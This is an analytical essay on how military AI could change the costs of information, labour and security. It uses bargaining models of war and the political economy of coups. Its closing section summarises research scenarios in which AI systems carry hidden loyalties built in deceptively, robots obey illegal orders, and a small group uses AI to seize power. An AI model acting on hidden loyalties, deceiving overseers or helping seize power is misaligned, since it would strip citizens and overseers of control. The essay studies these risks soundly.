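# Military AI development and how it could change the economics of information, labour and security

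## What military AI is, who builds it and what it could make cheaper

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces and intelligence services build, buy or adapt for their own use. It includes both an office assistant that summarises a staff officer's email and a drone that steers itself into a tank. The Duke University economist Daniel Gross, in *Comment on Scharre*, traces autonomy in weapons back through unmanned aircraft and heat-seeking missiles to radar that aimed guns and to the automatic machine gun. He writes that a person still identified the target and chose to attack it with all of these weapons. AI could take over those tasks, along with much of the watching, reading, planning and programming that surrounds them.

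### Three families of system

A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or plans, while a person makes the decision. In the 1980s DARPA, the research funding agency of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also named the Department of War since 2025), paid for an early example, an experimental tool that planned routes for supplies and personnel. US forces used it in the Gulf War. Gross repeats a claim that the savings matched everything DARPA had spent on AI research over the previous thirty years. He is right to present this only as a claim, because a funding agency benefits from such a figure.

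Autonomy in vehicles and weapons is the kind of military AI that most people picture. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Scharre describes an example from his 2024 visit to Ukraine. Most drones in the war need a pilot with a radio link. Both armies jam these links, and a drone that loses its link is useless. Ukrainian developers call their solution the "autonomous last mile". The pilot flies the drone towards the target, marks the target and lets go of the controls. Software then locks onto a patch of pixels and keeps the drone centred on it until it hits. The version Scharre watched on a test range was made by "essentially a guy in his garage" and used no sophisticated machine learning.

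That drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot selected the target. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action once someone has activated it. The gap is narrower than it sounds, because an image classifier could select the target instead, and Scharre points out that image classifiers were already more than ten years old. But their age does not show how reliably one would tell a tank from a tractor through smoke and under camouflage.

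The newest family consists of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers train them on vast amounts of text and code, and people use them to draft, summarise, translate, program or look for flaws in software. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. The Pentagon offers several through a portal called GenAI.mil, which already had Google's Gemini when officials announced on 31 August 2026 that Grok and ChatGPT were joining it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An army can use such a model for much of the same work as an insurance company. Cyber operations are the obvious exception, because a model that finds flaws for engineers to repair also finds flaws that an attacker can exploit.

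The families overlap. A general-purpose model can be part of a decision-support system, and according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the Pentagon has begun deploying frontier models tuned for military work.

### Who builds it

State laboratories, such as the US Air Force Research Laboratory, do research in-house. Arms makers such as Lockheed Martin sell aircraft, missiles and the software inside them. Newer defence firms, often start-ups, tend to begin with the software. Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged all four to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

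In a DARPA programme that began in 2019, companies entered AI pilots in simulated dogfights. Heron Systems, a firm that according to Scharre nobody had heard of, beat the arms maker Lockheed Martin in the final. Heron's AI pilot then beat an experienced Air Force pilot, who never got a shot off. Heron had set a hundred AI agents to fly against one another in simulation until the winner had more than thirty years of flight time. The AI pilot often took head-on gunshots at closing speeds of hundreds of miles an hour, a move that human pilots are not allowed to practise because of the risk of collision. A simulator removes that danger, so the contest is better evidence of how quickly a small firm can generate training data than of how a real dogfight would go. DARPA moved on to real flights in late 2022, with AI agents in an F-16. Shield AI, one of the newer defence firms, bought Heron.

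The state was the main funder and main customer for the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft, so it could decide what to build, who might see it and whether anyone else ever got it. *The AI Grand Bargain*, by two former White House officials, Buchanan and Collins (2025), lists nuclear weapons, space travel and stealth among the technologies that came out of government projects or large public funding. Scaling up AI, by contrast, "has been essentially a private-sector activity", they write. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, and quotes OpenAI researchers who find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country.

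AI research is more than sixty years old, and Gross notes that the Pentagon was its leading patron for most of that time. But the Pentagon did not pay for the recent growth in scale, so it now buys in a market that exists mainly for other customers. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, and unlike a bomb factory, the firms that sell it can survive without the military's business.

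### The three questions

The three concerns about military AI are whether military programmes speed up gains in AI capability, whether they intensify competition between states, and whether they shift control between governments and the companies that develop the models.

Military money could speed up AI development by paying for research or computing power that no company would fund. It could equally be spent on adapting models that civilian customers have already paid for, or slow civilian work by hiring away its engineers. Scharre judged in 2024 that the AI on the battlefield was several years behind the state of the art, which suggests that armies are adapting existing technology, at least for drones. Economists have not settled the question. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2025 volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, Agrawal,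 Gans and colleagues ask what a country gains and loses when its government draws private talent into defence work, but they leave the answer to future research.

Rivalry between states is partly a problem of missing information. Analysts can count missile silos on a satellite photograph, but they cannot judge the quality of a rival's targeting software that way. A government that does not know how good that software is may assume the worst and build more weapons, or strike first. Agrawal and colleagues also list this problem among their open questions. They report a reason for doubt from the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who argues that willingness to endure losses often decides a conflict as much as firepower does. AI may change how much harm a country can inflict without much changing its resolve.

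Governments pay for military AI but companies own the models, so it is unclear who controls it. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", one that would seldom decline a request. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that Anthropic refused to drop its own limits and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The designation, which an appeals court upheld in September, bars a supplier's products from specified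 government contracts. Few governments could apply that kind of pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that in a dispute the companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models.

### What could become cheaper

Most arguments about these questions depend on costs. Economists call the cost of one more unit the marginal cost. In photography, the marginal cost of a picture fell from the price of a frame of film and its developing to almost nothing when people switched from film cameras to phones. When marginal cost falls this sharply, people produce more instead of just saving money, so they take a thousand pictures where they used to take twenty-four.

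When AI gets cheaper, it replaces its substitutes and makes its complements more valuable. Cheap digital cameras, for example, ruined the film business because they were a substitute for film. Storage is a complement to digital cameras, so as people took more pictures, they would pay more to store them and to find the good ones. A spillover is a benefit that research paid for by one party brings to others. The Pentagon paid to develop GPS, and a taxi driver in Lagos can use it for free to find an address.

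Much like a phone camera, AI costs a lot to develop and little to use. Scharre cites independent estimates that the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost around $50 million. Running a trained model over one more hour of drone video costs very little by comparison. Gross divides the combat uses of AI into two kinds. Software that automates routine tasks, such as picking out possible targets, complements skilled people by freeing their time for cases that need judgement, while software that undertakes complex tasks, such as coordinating huge numbers of expendable drones, substitutes for people. One program can do both, for example by replacing the junior analyst who watched the footage and making the senior analyst who interprets it more valuable.

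Three costs matter most for armies and police forces. The first is the cost of information, which includes collecting facts, sorting them, checking them and hiding them. The Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) gives examples of each. Small robotic sensors can collect information, and neural networks can sort it, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven, where they label objects in drone video. Other software helps with checking by detecting automated accounts and false stories. The technique that produces fake images can also produce camouflage and decoys, which hide things from an enemy's sensors. Because AI could make all of these cheaper together, it may not leave armies better informed.

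Sorting information is often the bottleneck. The Center for a New American Security cites a study which found that 80 to 90 percent of banks' reports on suspicious transactions yielded nothing of value. Surveillance of citizens has the same bottleneck, because people have to watch the footage if software can't analyse it. China has about half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras, according to figures Scharre uses, and the authorities there increasingly run facial and gait recognition on the footage.

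Military AI could also change the cost of labour, including that of analysts, soldiers, police and AI engineers. Gross suspects that its most valuable uses may be well away from combat, in recruiting and training, predicting when equipment will fail, and reviewing millions of hours of surveillance video. AI may substitute for analysts and police, but it increases demand for AI engineers, since every army that wants the systems also wants the people who can build them. The Center for a New American Security expected machine learning to put cyber capabilities that once required a government's resources within reach of small groups and even individuals.

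The economics of security depend on how the cost of attack compares with the cost of protection. In an invented example, a person needs an hour, at $30, to write a tailored email that could trick someone into giving up a password, and one email in a hundred works. Each break-in then costs the attacker $3,000. If software writes equally convincing emails for ten cents each, a break-in costs $10. If the defender then buys an AI-based filter that stops nine in ten of the emails that would have worked, the cost of a break-in rises to $100, which is still a thirtieth of the original, and the defender has to pay for the filter. A better or cheaper filter might leave the defender ahead. AI changes the costs of both attack and protection, so which side gains depends on both. In a contest that DARPA held in 2016, autonomous programs searched their opponents' software for flaws to exploit while patching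 their own.

### How the framing developed

People have studied these subjects together since at least 2017, when Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. They asked how AI would affect military, information and economic superiority, which correspond roughly to the costs of security, information and labour. They expected AI to create new military capabilities and make existing ones affordable to more actors.

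Much of the writing that followed was about who would lead in AI. *Artificial intelligence international competition and the balance of power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". It also cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who wanted a national strategy for AI like the one the United States had for space technology in the Cold War.

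Economists discussed military AI at an NBER conference in Toronto in September 2024, which led to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Scharre's chapter names four "battlegrounds": data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. In his reply, Gross reads this as a theory that military strength comes from controlling resources, much like theories of why one firm outcompetes another. He raises the same objection that people make to those theories, which is that owning the resources is not enough because someone has to make them work together. The resources also do not transfer freely from one use to another. Scharre himself observes that more data on Chinese faces will not help China train an AI fighter pilot.

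According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a February 2026 OpenAI paper argues that drone swarms and cyberattacks are a distraction, because economic strength and general-purpose technology have mattered more in the long run than particular weapons. That view has historical support, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which sells a general-purpose technology.

### Why evidence is hard to get

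Agrawal and colleagues say their volume mixes theory and thought pieces with empirical studies partly because data on AI and political economy are scarce. Secrecy makes the shortage worse for military AI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept, a US news site, had to sue to obtain. Gross, writing in late 2024, saw no AI revolution in combat but conceded that armed forces might already have undisclosed capabilities, since they often classify their most advanced technology. A lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that a military AI system does not exist.

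Some of the missing information comes from sellers. Scharre reports that one Ukrainian company has claimed that it built a fully autonomous weapon and that the weapon had been used in combat, but that nobody has independently verified this. The claim may be true, but it would attract buyers even if it were false. OpenAI also has an interest in how it describes the limits in its contracts, though readers might be able to compare its description with the contracts themselves.

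Armies at war have their own reasons to distort the record. They publish videos of drones that hit their targets but seldom of ones that missed, so a success rate based on published videos will be too high. The videos may also be forged. In 2018 the Center for a New American Security predicted that forged audio and video would probably be able to fool untrained listeners and viewers in less than five years, or by 2023.

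## Theory of cheaper information and cheaper force in war

Theory from the economics of AI deals with what happens in war when information gets cheaper, and theory from research on why wars start deals with what happens when fighting gets cheaper. Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who stresses the willingness to endure losses, has written on both.

### Why cheap prediction could make people more valuable

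Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that better AI will make people more important to an army. They first set out the steps of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

They define prediction as filling in missing information from the information available. A program that labels a grey shape in drone video as a lorry is predicting in this sense, even though the lorry is already there. Machine learning has made this kind of prediction much cheaper.

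A decision also needs data to predict from, a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be, and an action. Suppose a program estimates a 90 percent chance that the lorry carries ammunition and a 10 percent chance that it carries a family. A commander who counts destroying the ammunition as a gain of 1 and killing the family as a loss of 20 should hold fire, because the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. If a better program puts the chance of ammunition at 99 percent, the expected value is +0.79 and the same commander should fire. The program estimates the probabilities, but a person has to choose the loss of 20, and another army might set it at 2 or 2,000.

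Data and judgement are complements of prediction, so they become more valuable as its price falls. An army that can afford ten times as many predictions, for example, needs people to weigh the outcomes much more often.

Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for an exception when someone can write down in advance what to do in each case. One act of judgement then covers thousands of decisions, and the machine can do the rest. For example, an air force could order a new rotor blade whenever the predicted chance of failure passes a set level. Authority then moves up to whoever sets that level. Where cases vary too much for a rule, people have to judge each one, and authority moves down to those at the scene. General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps wrote of the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose choices can have political consequences.

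Military work therefore divides according to how good the data are and how hard the judgement is. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of the work, while strategy and command have neither. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so they suit people working with machines. Automation is most dangerous when the goal is clear and the data are poor, because a weapon with clear instructions may then act on a bad prediction and fire on civilians or its own side.

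War produces poor data more often than business does. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its panels because he thought nobody could write software for it that would be reliable when first used. Programmers would have to guess what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, and they could not test the system under realistic conditions. Parnas noted that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to make them. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. His objection is weaker for a war that lasts years, since programmers can use data from one month's fighting to revise the software for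 the next.

The enemy can also adapt to military AI. If a program becomes good at recognising tanks, the enemy can disguise its tanks, feed the program false data or stop using tanks. It can also make human judgement harder, for instance by making every target morally controversial. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many others expect it to make them faster.

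### How the argument fares against models that act

In 2020 it was reasonable to describe nearly every impressive AI achievement as successful prediction. Developers now also sell agents, models that take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out over many steps. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of telling a system to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000. The agent would have to decide what to sell, what to charge and when to give up. Language models still work by predicting text, but the text now includes decisions about what to do next. According to Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), armed forces are deploying such agents for intelligence analysis, data fusion and battle management.

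*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that agents increasingly take over the judgement that earlier economic models reserved for people, and that the capacity to check the agents' work becomes scarce instead. The cost of doing a task by machine falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking it falls much less because checking depends on human time and experience. Where checking costs too much, competition still pushes firms to use the unchecked output. The model is theoretical, but an army under fire would face at least as much pressure as a firm to use unchecked output.

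*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates two meanings of judgement: setting preferences and evaluating output. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument holds up better for preferences. No model, however capable, can discover the correct value of the 20 in the lorry example, because the number represents what an army is willing to do. A model can still supply a number. In *The Prompt War* (2025), a language model deciding on military interventions gave more weight to the chance of victory and to domestic support than to the costs. But a government that acts on those weights has accepted them, even if it never examined them. Agents also make preferences harder to specify, because nobody can foresee every situation that a long plan will run into, a problem economists know from writing contracts.

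Evaluating output is a weaker foundation for the argument, because it has value only while models make mistakes that people can catch and armies give people time to catch them. Suppose an officer works ten hours a day and spends thirty minutes on each of 20 proposed targets. If software then proposes 200, the army can find nine more officers or give each target three minutes. The officer's time has become more valuable in either case, but the theory does not predict which the army will choose. Davidovic thinks that agents pose a risk to human judgement in targeting that may be impossible to mitigate. Her preprint has not been peer reviewed, but the concern is plausible, because an officer who approves a conclusion that an agent reached in fifty steps may exercise little judgement.

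The number of people who can judge well may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that people acquire expertise by doing routine work, so an army that automates the jobs of its junior analysts could run short of senior ones later. Those who remain may lose practice. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, says users must stay able to criticise what AI shows them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found scant evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its users sharp, or even monitoring the effects.

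People will therefore matter more in the sense that each of their decisions will govern more machine activity, but armies may not need more people, and the people they have may not exercise more control. The formal economics behind the argument also supports a more cautious conclusion. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, and that in complex environments much depends on whether better prediction allows automated decisions. AI agents make automated decisions possible in many more cases.

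The claim is also hard to test as stated. In a talk reported by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Goldfarb defined judgement as anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data. Under a definition this broad, judgement will always seem important because it includes whatever machines cannot yet do. A better test would measure how often a person's review changes the outcome in a particular task, such as approving a strike.

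### The bargaining model of war

Judgement includes deciding what is worth a war. Political scientists usually analyse that decision with a model from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon asks why wars happen when fighting destroys lives and wealth, and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would have settled. The winner's gains don't explain the war, because the winner could have had the same gains by agreement without those losses.

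Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize, such as a province, that is worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side the equivalent of 10. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, so A accepts any share above 50. It is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so B concedes up to 70. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to a war. The width of this bargaining range, 20, is the sum of the two costs. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c* terms are the costs. He assumes that the states can divide the prize and that neither government is risk-seeking.

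If AI halved both costs, as it might if machines took over more of the fighting, A would want at least 55 and B would concede at most 65. The range of acceptable deals would be narrower but would still exist, so lower costs do not cause a war by themselves. They do, however, leave less room for the two sides to disagree about who would win.

Suppose next that A secretly develops a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.75, while B still believes that it is 0.6.

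| A's true chance | B's estimate of it | Cost to each side | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 55 | 65 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 10 | 65 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 5 | 70 | 65 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 5 | 70 | 80 | Yes |

The two estimates differ by 0.15, which on a prize of 100 shrinks the bargaining range by 15 points. If war costs each side 10, the combined costs of 20 exceed that reduction, so a deal is still possible despite the secret. If it costs each side 5, the combined costs are only 10 and no deal is possible, although one would be if B knew the truth.

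Even when a deal exists, the two states may fail to find it. With costs of 10, B might offer A a share of 55, thinking that A will accept anything above 50, but A would refuse because it now wants at least 65.

### Strength that a state cannot show

A could try to avoid the war by telling B about its new weapon. But A would have reason to make the same claim without the weapon, since B might then concede more, so B learns nothing from the claim. Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

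Proof is more convincing than words, but it can destroy the advantage. If A's new strength comes from a flaw in the software of B's air defences, showing B the flaw allows B to repair it, and A's chance of winning falls back to 0.6. Lindsay's short paper *The More Dismal Science* (2024) applies this reasoning to military AI. Many plans for using it depend on speed, stealth and surprise. A state that reveals such a capability to deter an enemy also gives the enemy a chance to prepare for it, so the capability cannot do much to prevent a war, though it may help to win one.

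Japan faced this choice before it attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise. Fearon argues that Japan could not persuade the Russians by announcing how good its army was, because they would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining its war plan would have reduced its chance of winning.

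Secrecy matters less for some kinds of military AI. A state can probably display a thousand drones without revealing much that would help an enemy stop them, and a weapon that one enemy has already faced may deter the next. Secrecy matters most in cyber operations, which rely on hidden flaws.

### Cheap force and the will to fight

Lindsay asks how AI might change each of the four parts of the simplest bargaining model: the power to win, the costs of fighting, each side's demands, and uncertainty about any of these. An increase in power that both sides can see need not cause a war. If B knows that A's chance of winning has risen to 0.75, B concedes more and A gets a larger share without fighting.

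The effect of lower costs depends on whose costs fall. AI can protect a state's own soldiers while making it easier to kill the enemy's. If A's cost falls from 10 to 5, B's rises to 20, and A's chance of winning is 0.6, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war runs from 55 to 80. This range is wider than before and has shifted in A's favour. It narrows only if the two sides' combined cost falls.

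But a state also shows how much it cares by the losses it is willing to accept. A signal is informative only if a less determined state would not want to send it. Moving 5,000 soldiers to a place where they might die can therefore show resolve in a way that moving 5,000 drones there may not. Lindsay writes that automated forces have "no skin in the game". The opponent cannot tell whether a government chose machines because they work best or because it fears casualties. Game theorists call this pooling, because both kinds of government behave alike.

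An opponent who suspects weak resolve may test it by killing people instead of fighting the machines. Lindsay cites research on Pakistan which found that militants under drone attack tended to attack civilians more often. This fits his explanation, but militants might also have turned to civilians because soldiers had become harder to reach, or for revenge.

Machines still cost money, however, and Fearon counts building weapons among the costly signals, so a state that spends a tenth of its budget on drones reveals something about its priorities. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and Robots*, asks whether a conflict could be "costless" and still be a war. Lindsay points out that both sides in Ukraine use drones in a long war of attrition, so that war is far from costless. Governments may still expect wars to cost little, and *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns that those that give up soldiers for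 unmanned weapons risk "sticker shock" when they discover what a war costs. In the bargaining model, such a government behaves as though its cost were 5 when it is really 10 or more, so it refuses settlements that it should accept.

AI can also change the demands by giving states more to fight over. Lindsay suggests that the chipmaker TSMC, for example, may make Taiwan more important to the United States. If the prize is worth 200 instead of 100 and each side's cost stays at 10, A's secret weapon accounts for 30 points, but the range is only 20 wide. The deal fails, as it did when the costs were halved, because doubling the prize also halves the cost of war relative to the prize.

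Lindsay concludes that AI's net effect on war is indeterminate. One system can increase power, lower costs and add uncertainty at the same time, and governments differ in whether they care most about power, efficiency, influence or stability. He is right that the model gives no general answer, but it does imply that a capability that is cheap to use and secret is particularly dangerous in a dispute over something both sides value highly.

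### Whether better surveillance makes war less likely

AI could also reduce uncertainty by making it cheaper to watch an opponent. If hidden strength causes wars, a state that can see its rival's strength should be able to avoid some of them. Fearon shows that states that shared their private information would find settlements both prefer to fighting. Good surveillance could have a similar effect even if neither state agrees to share. If B's satellites and software detect A's new weapon, B raises its estimate to 0.75 and concedes up to 80. The deal that had failed at a cost of 5 then becomes possible again.

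This is a serious argument for expecting fewer wars, but it depends on which side gets the information. In 1904 Japan had by far the better intelligence service and knew Russia's strengths and weaknesses well, while Russia knew much less about Japan. Japan's intelligence helped it plan an effective attack but did nothing to correct Russia's overconfidence. Surveillance is more likely to prevent a war if it informs the side that would otherwise demand too much.

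Surveillance also reveals little about the quality of a rival's software or how many losses its government would accept. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy that knows it is being watched to produce more disinformation. A state that trusts its sensors too much could judge its rival less accurately than a state that knows it is guessing.

Better information cannot remove one cause of war, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 from next year onwards. With a cost of 10, fighting is worth 30 to B now but nothing next year, when A could therefore demand the whole prize. Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 60 to 40 to war, but A cannot commit to keeping that split once it is stronger. B attacks now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect A ever to attack.

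*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this problem to a United States that might gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. If rivals were very confident that the United States would gain this advantage and use it against them, it would struggle to promise restraint credibly, though this is perhaps possible with much policy effort and technical progress. Promises could work better while rivals are unsure. Their uncertainty may also help keep the peace, because a rival that doubts whether the United States will gain the advantage has less reason to attack first.

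## Theory of armies and states that need fewer people

The bargaining model treats each state as a single actor with a single cost of war. In practice, particular people bear that cost, and some of them can refuse. If machines replace soldiers, analysts and police, other people will bear the cost, and a government may need fewer people's consent.

### Who pays for a war fought with machines

The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that the average voter in a democracy has reason to prefer an army that substitutes capital, such as aircraft and missiles, for soldiers, and to support using it more readily. The rich pay a large share of the taxes that buy equipment, while conscription spreads the risk of death more evenly.

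In an invented example, five voters earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150, and a war would bring each of them a benefit worth 4. If the state fights with conscripts, each voter bears a cost of 5, so all five oppose the war. If it fights with machines that cost the same 25 in total and funds them with a flat income tax of 10 percent, the voters pay 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15. Three voters now gain from the war, one breaks even and the richest loses. A majority therefore favours the war, although it costs the country 25 and brings benefits worth 20.

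Caverley used the theory to explain why the United States relied so heavily on firepower in Vietnam. About 58,000 Americans died there, so many soldiers can still die in a war fought with a lot of capital. AI could let armies replace more people with capital, including in jobs that aircraft and artillery never did, such as guarding a base or watching a road.

### What soldiers can demand from a ruler

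Dictators have more to fear from their own armies than from voters. Dictators who keep soldiers out of repression are vulnerable to a popular uprising, as The American Prospect (2012) explains, but relying on soldiers exposes them to a coup. Gamal Abdel Nasser took power in Egypt through his alliances in the army, and he distrusted the army afterwards because another officer could do the same.

In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni built an economic model of what they call political moral hazard, in which the elite hires an army to protect its rule, but the army may use its strength to take over. To prevent that, the elite has to offer high wages and policy concessions. The model's "military" can include the secret police and other law-enforcement agencies, so it applies to much of the domestic security work that AI might automate.

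How much soldiers must be paid to stay loyal depends on what they could gain by rebelling. If control of the state is worth 100 a year and a coup has a 40% chance of succeeding, soldiers who get nothing from a failed coup must be paid at least 40 a year. If an oil discovery raises the value of control to 200, they must be paid at least 80. Acemoglu and colleagues find that resource wealth makes repression more valuable to the elite but also more expensive, so its overall effect on a regime that relies on repression is ambiguous.

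The ruler would not have to give a machine a share of the 100, but the people who control it might demand one. Suppose 20 operators command a force that does the work of 1,000 soldiers. They could plot more easily than 1,000 people, so their coup might succeed with probability 0.6. The ruler would then have to pay them 60 in total, or 3 each, compared with 0.04 for each soldier before. He gains from the change only if he can watch or replace 20 people more easily than 1,000. That seems likely, but it does not follow from the model.

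### The arithmetic of refusal

Recent arguments about AI and political power share the claim that a ruler who needs fewer people to cooperate faces fewer refusals. Suppose an order to clear a square of protesters needs 1,000 willing people, and 30 percent of those asked refuse. The ruler has to ask about 1,429 people, of whom about 429 refuse. If 20 people can run a system that does the same job, he has to ask about 29, of whom about 9 refuse.

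These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The table's last column adds 300 technicians and suppliers whose cooperation the system might also need.

| Share who refuse | People to ask for 1,000 soldiers | People to ask for 20 operators | People to ask for 20 operators and 300 support staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,429 | 29 | 458 |
| 60% | 2,500 | 50 | 800 |
| 95% | 20,000 | 400 | 6,400 |

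The proportion of spare manpower is the same in each column, but the ruler can ask only a limited number of people. If 95 percent of an army of 10,000 refuse, the remaining 500 are too few to clear the square by hand but 25 times as many as would be needed with machines. Secrecy also becomes easier, because 9 people who refused can warn the public less effectively than 429 can.

A small crew helps the ruler only if he can choose its members. If he needs all of 20 particular operators, cannot replace any of them, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a thousand. However, most governments can choose whom they appoint to sensitive posts and would look for people unlikely to refuse.

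### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from single orders to whole societies. Its premises are that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, that AI could replace people in all of these roles, and that competition will push states to let it. It concludes that citizens could permanently lose influence over the state even if nobody plans this and every AI system does what its users ask.

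Security forces currently restrain a government in two ways. They are recruited from the population, so if the government harms the population too much, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance to help the state stop protests before they grow. Elections could continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the public between them.

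*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to commanders, claiming that they will "inevitably" conclude that faster and potentially cheaper machines should replace human operators. That claim is too strong, because both armies in Ukraine use drones heavily and still need large numbers of soldiers, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect better AI to make people more important. But the paper is right to ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. It holds that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war.

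The closest example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can act more independently of the public. The comparison is better evidence about taxes than about armies, since an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers and, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, may have to pay them more. Norway was already a democracy when it began producing oil in the 1970s and has remained one, so established institutions can survive this kind of income, though Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything else.

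The argument also depends on how far the technology advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped at machines that need large human crews, soldiers would keep much of their bargaining power.

### Coups by a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about people who deliberately seize power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. Its premise is that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people, and its developers could make it loyal to one person. A head of state, a military officer or the chief executive of an AI company could then take over, even in an established democracy.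 The plotters would not have to automate the whole army, because some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as one example of human refusal. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out the order, but the next official in line complied. Because Nixon needed only one willing person, the two refusals delayed him by a few hours, although the public reaction later helped to end his presidency.

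The report describes three ways AI could reduce the number of people a plotter needs. The first is open loyalty. In one scenario, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders. The second is hidden loyalty, in which a company executive has AI systems build a secret allegiance into their successors, which eventually reach the armed forces. Forethought concedes that training an AI to deceive in this way is currently difficult and that the deception is easy to detect, but it expects both to change.

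The third is exclusive access to powerful AI, which a small group could use to hack the army's machines. If many of those machines share the same software, one flaw could let an attacker disable or take over all of them, which no attacker can do to 1,000 soldiers. The 20 operators might then all refuse to take part and still fail to stop the coup.

Forethought, writing in April 2025, says that these scenarios require far more capable AI than existed then. Open and hidden loyalty also require governments or armies to deploy AI that obeys the wrong person. But machines could instead be more reliable than soldiers at refusing illegal orders. People carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so an army of machines that consistently refused to take part in one would be an improvement.

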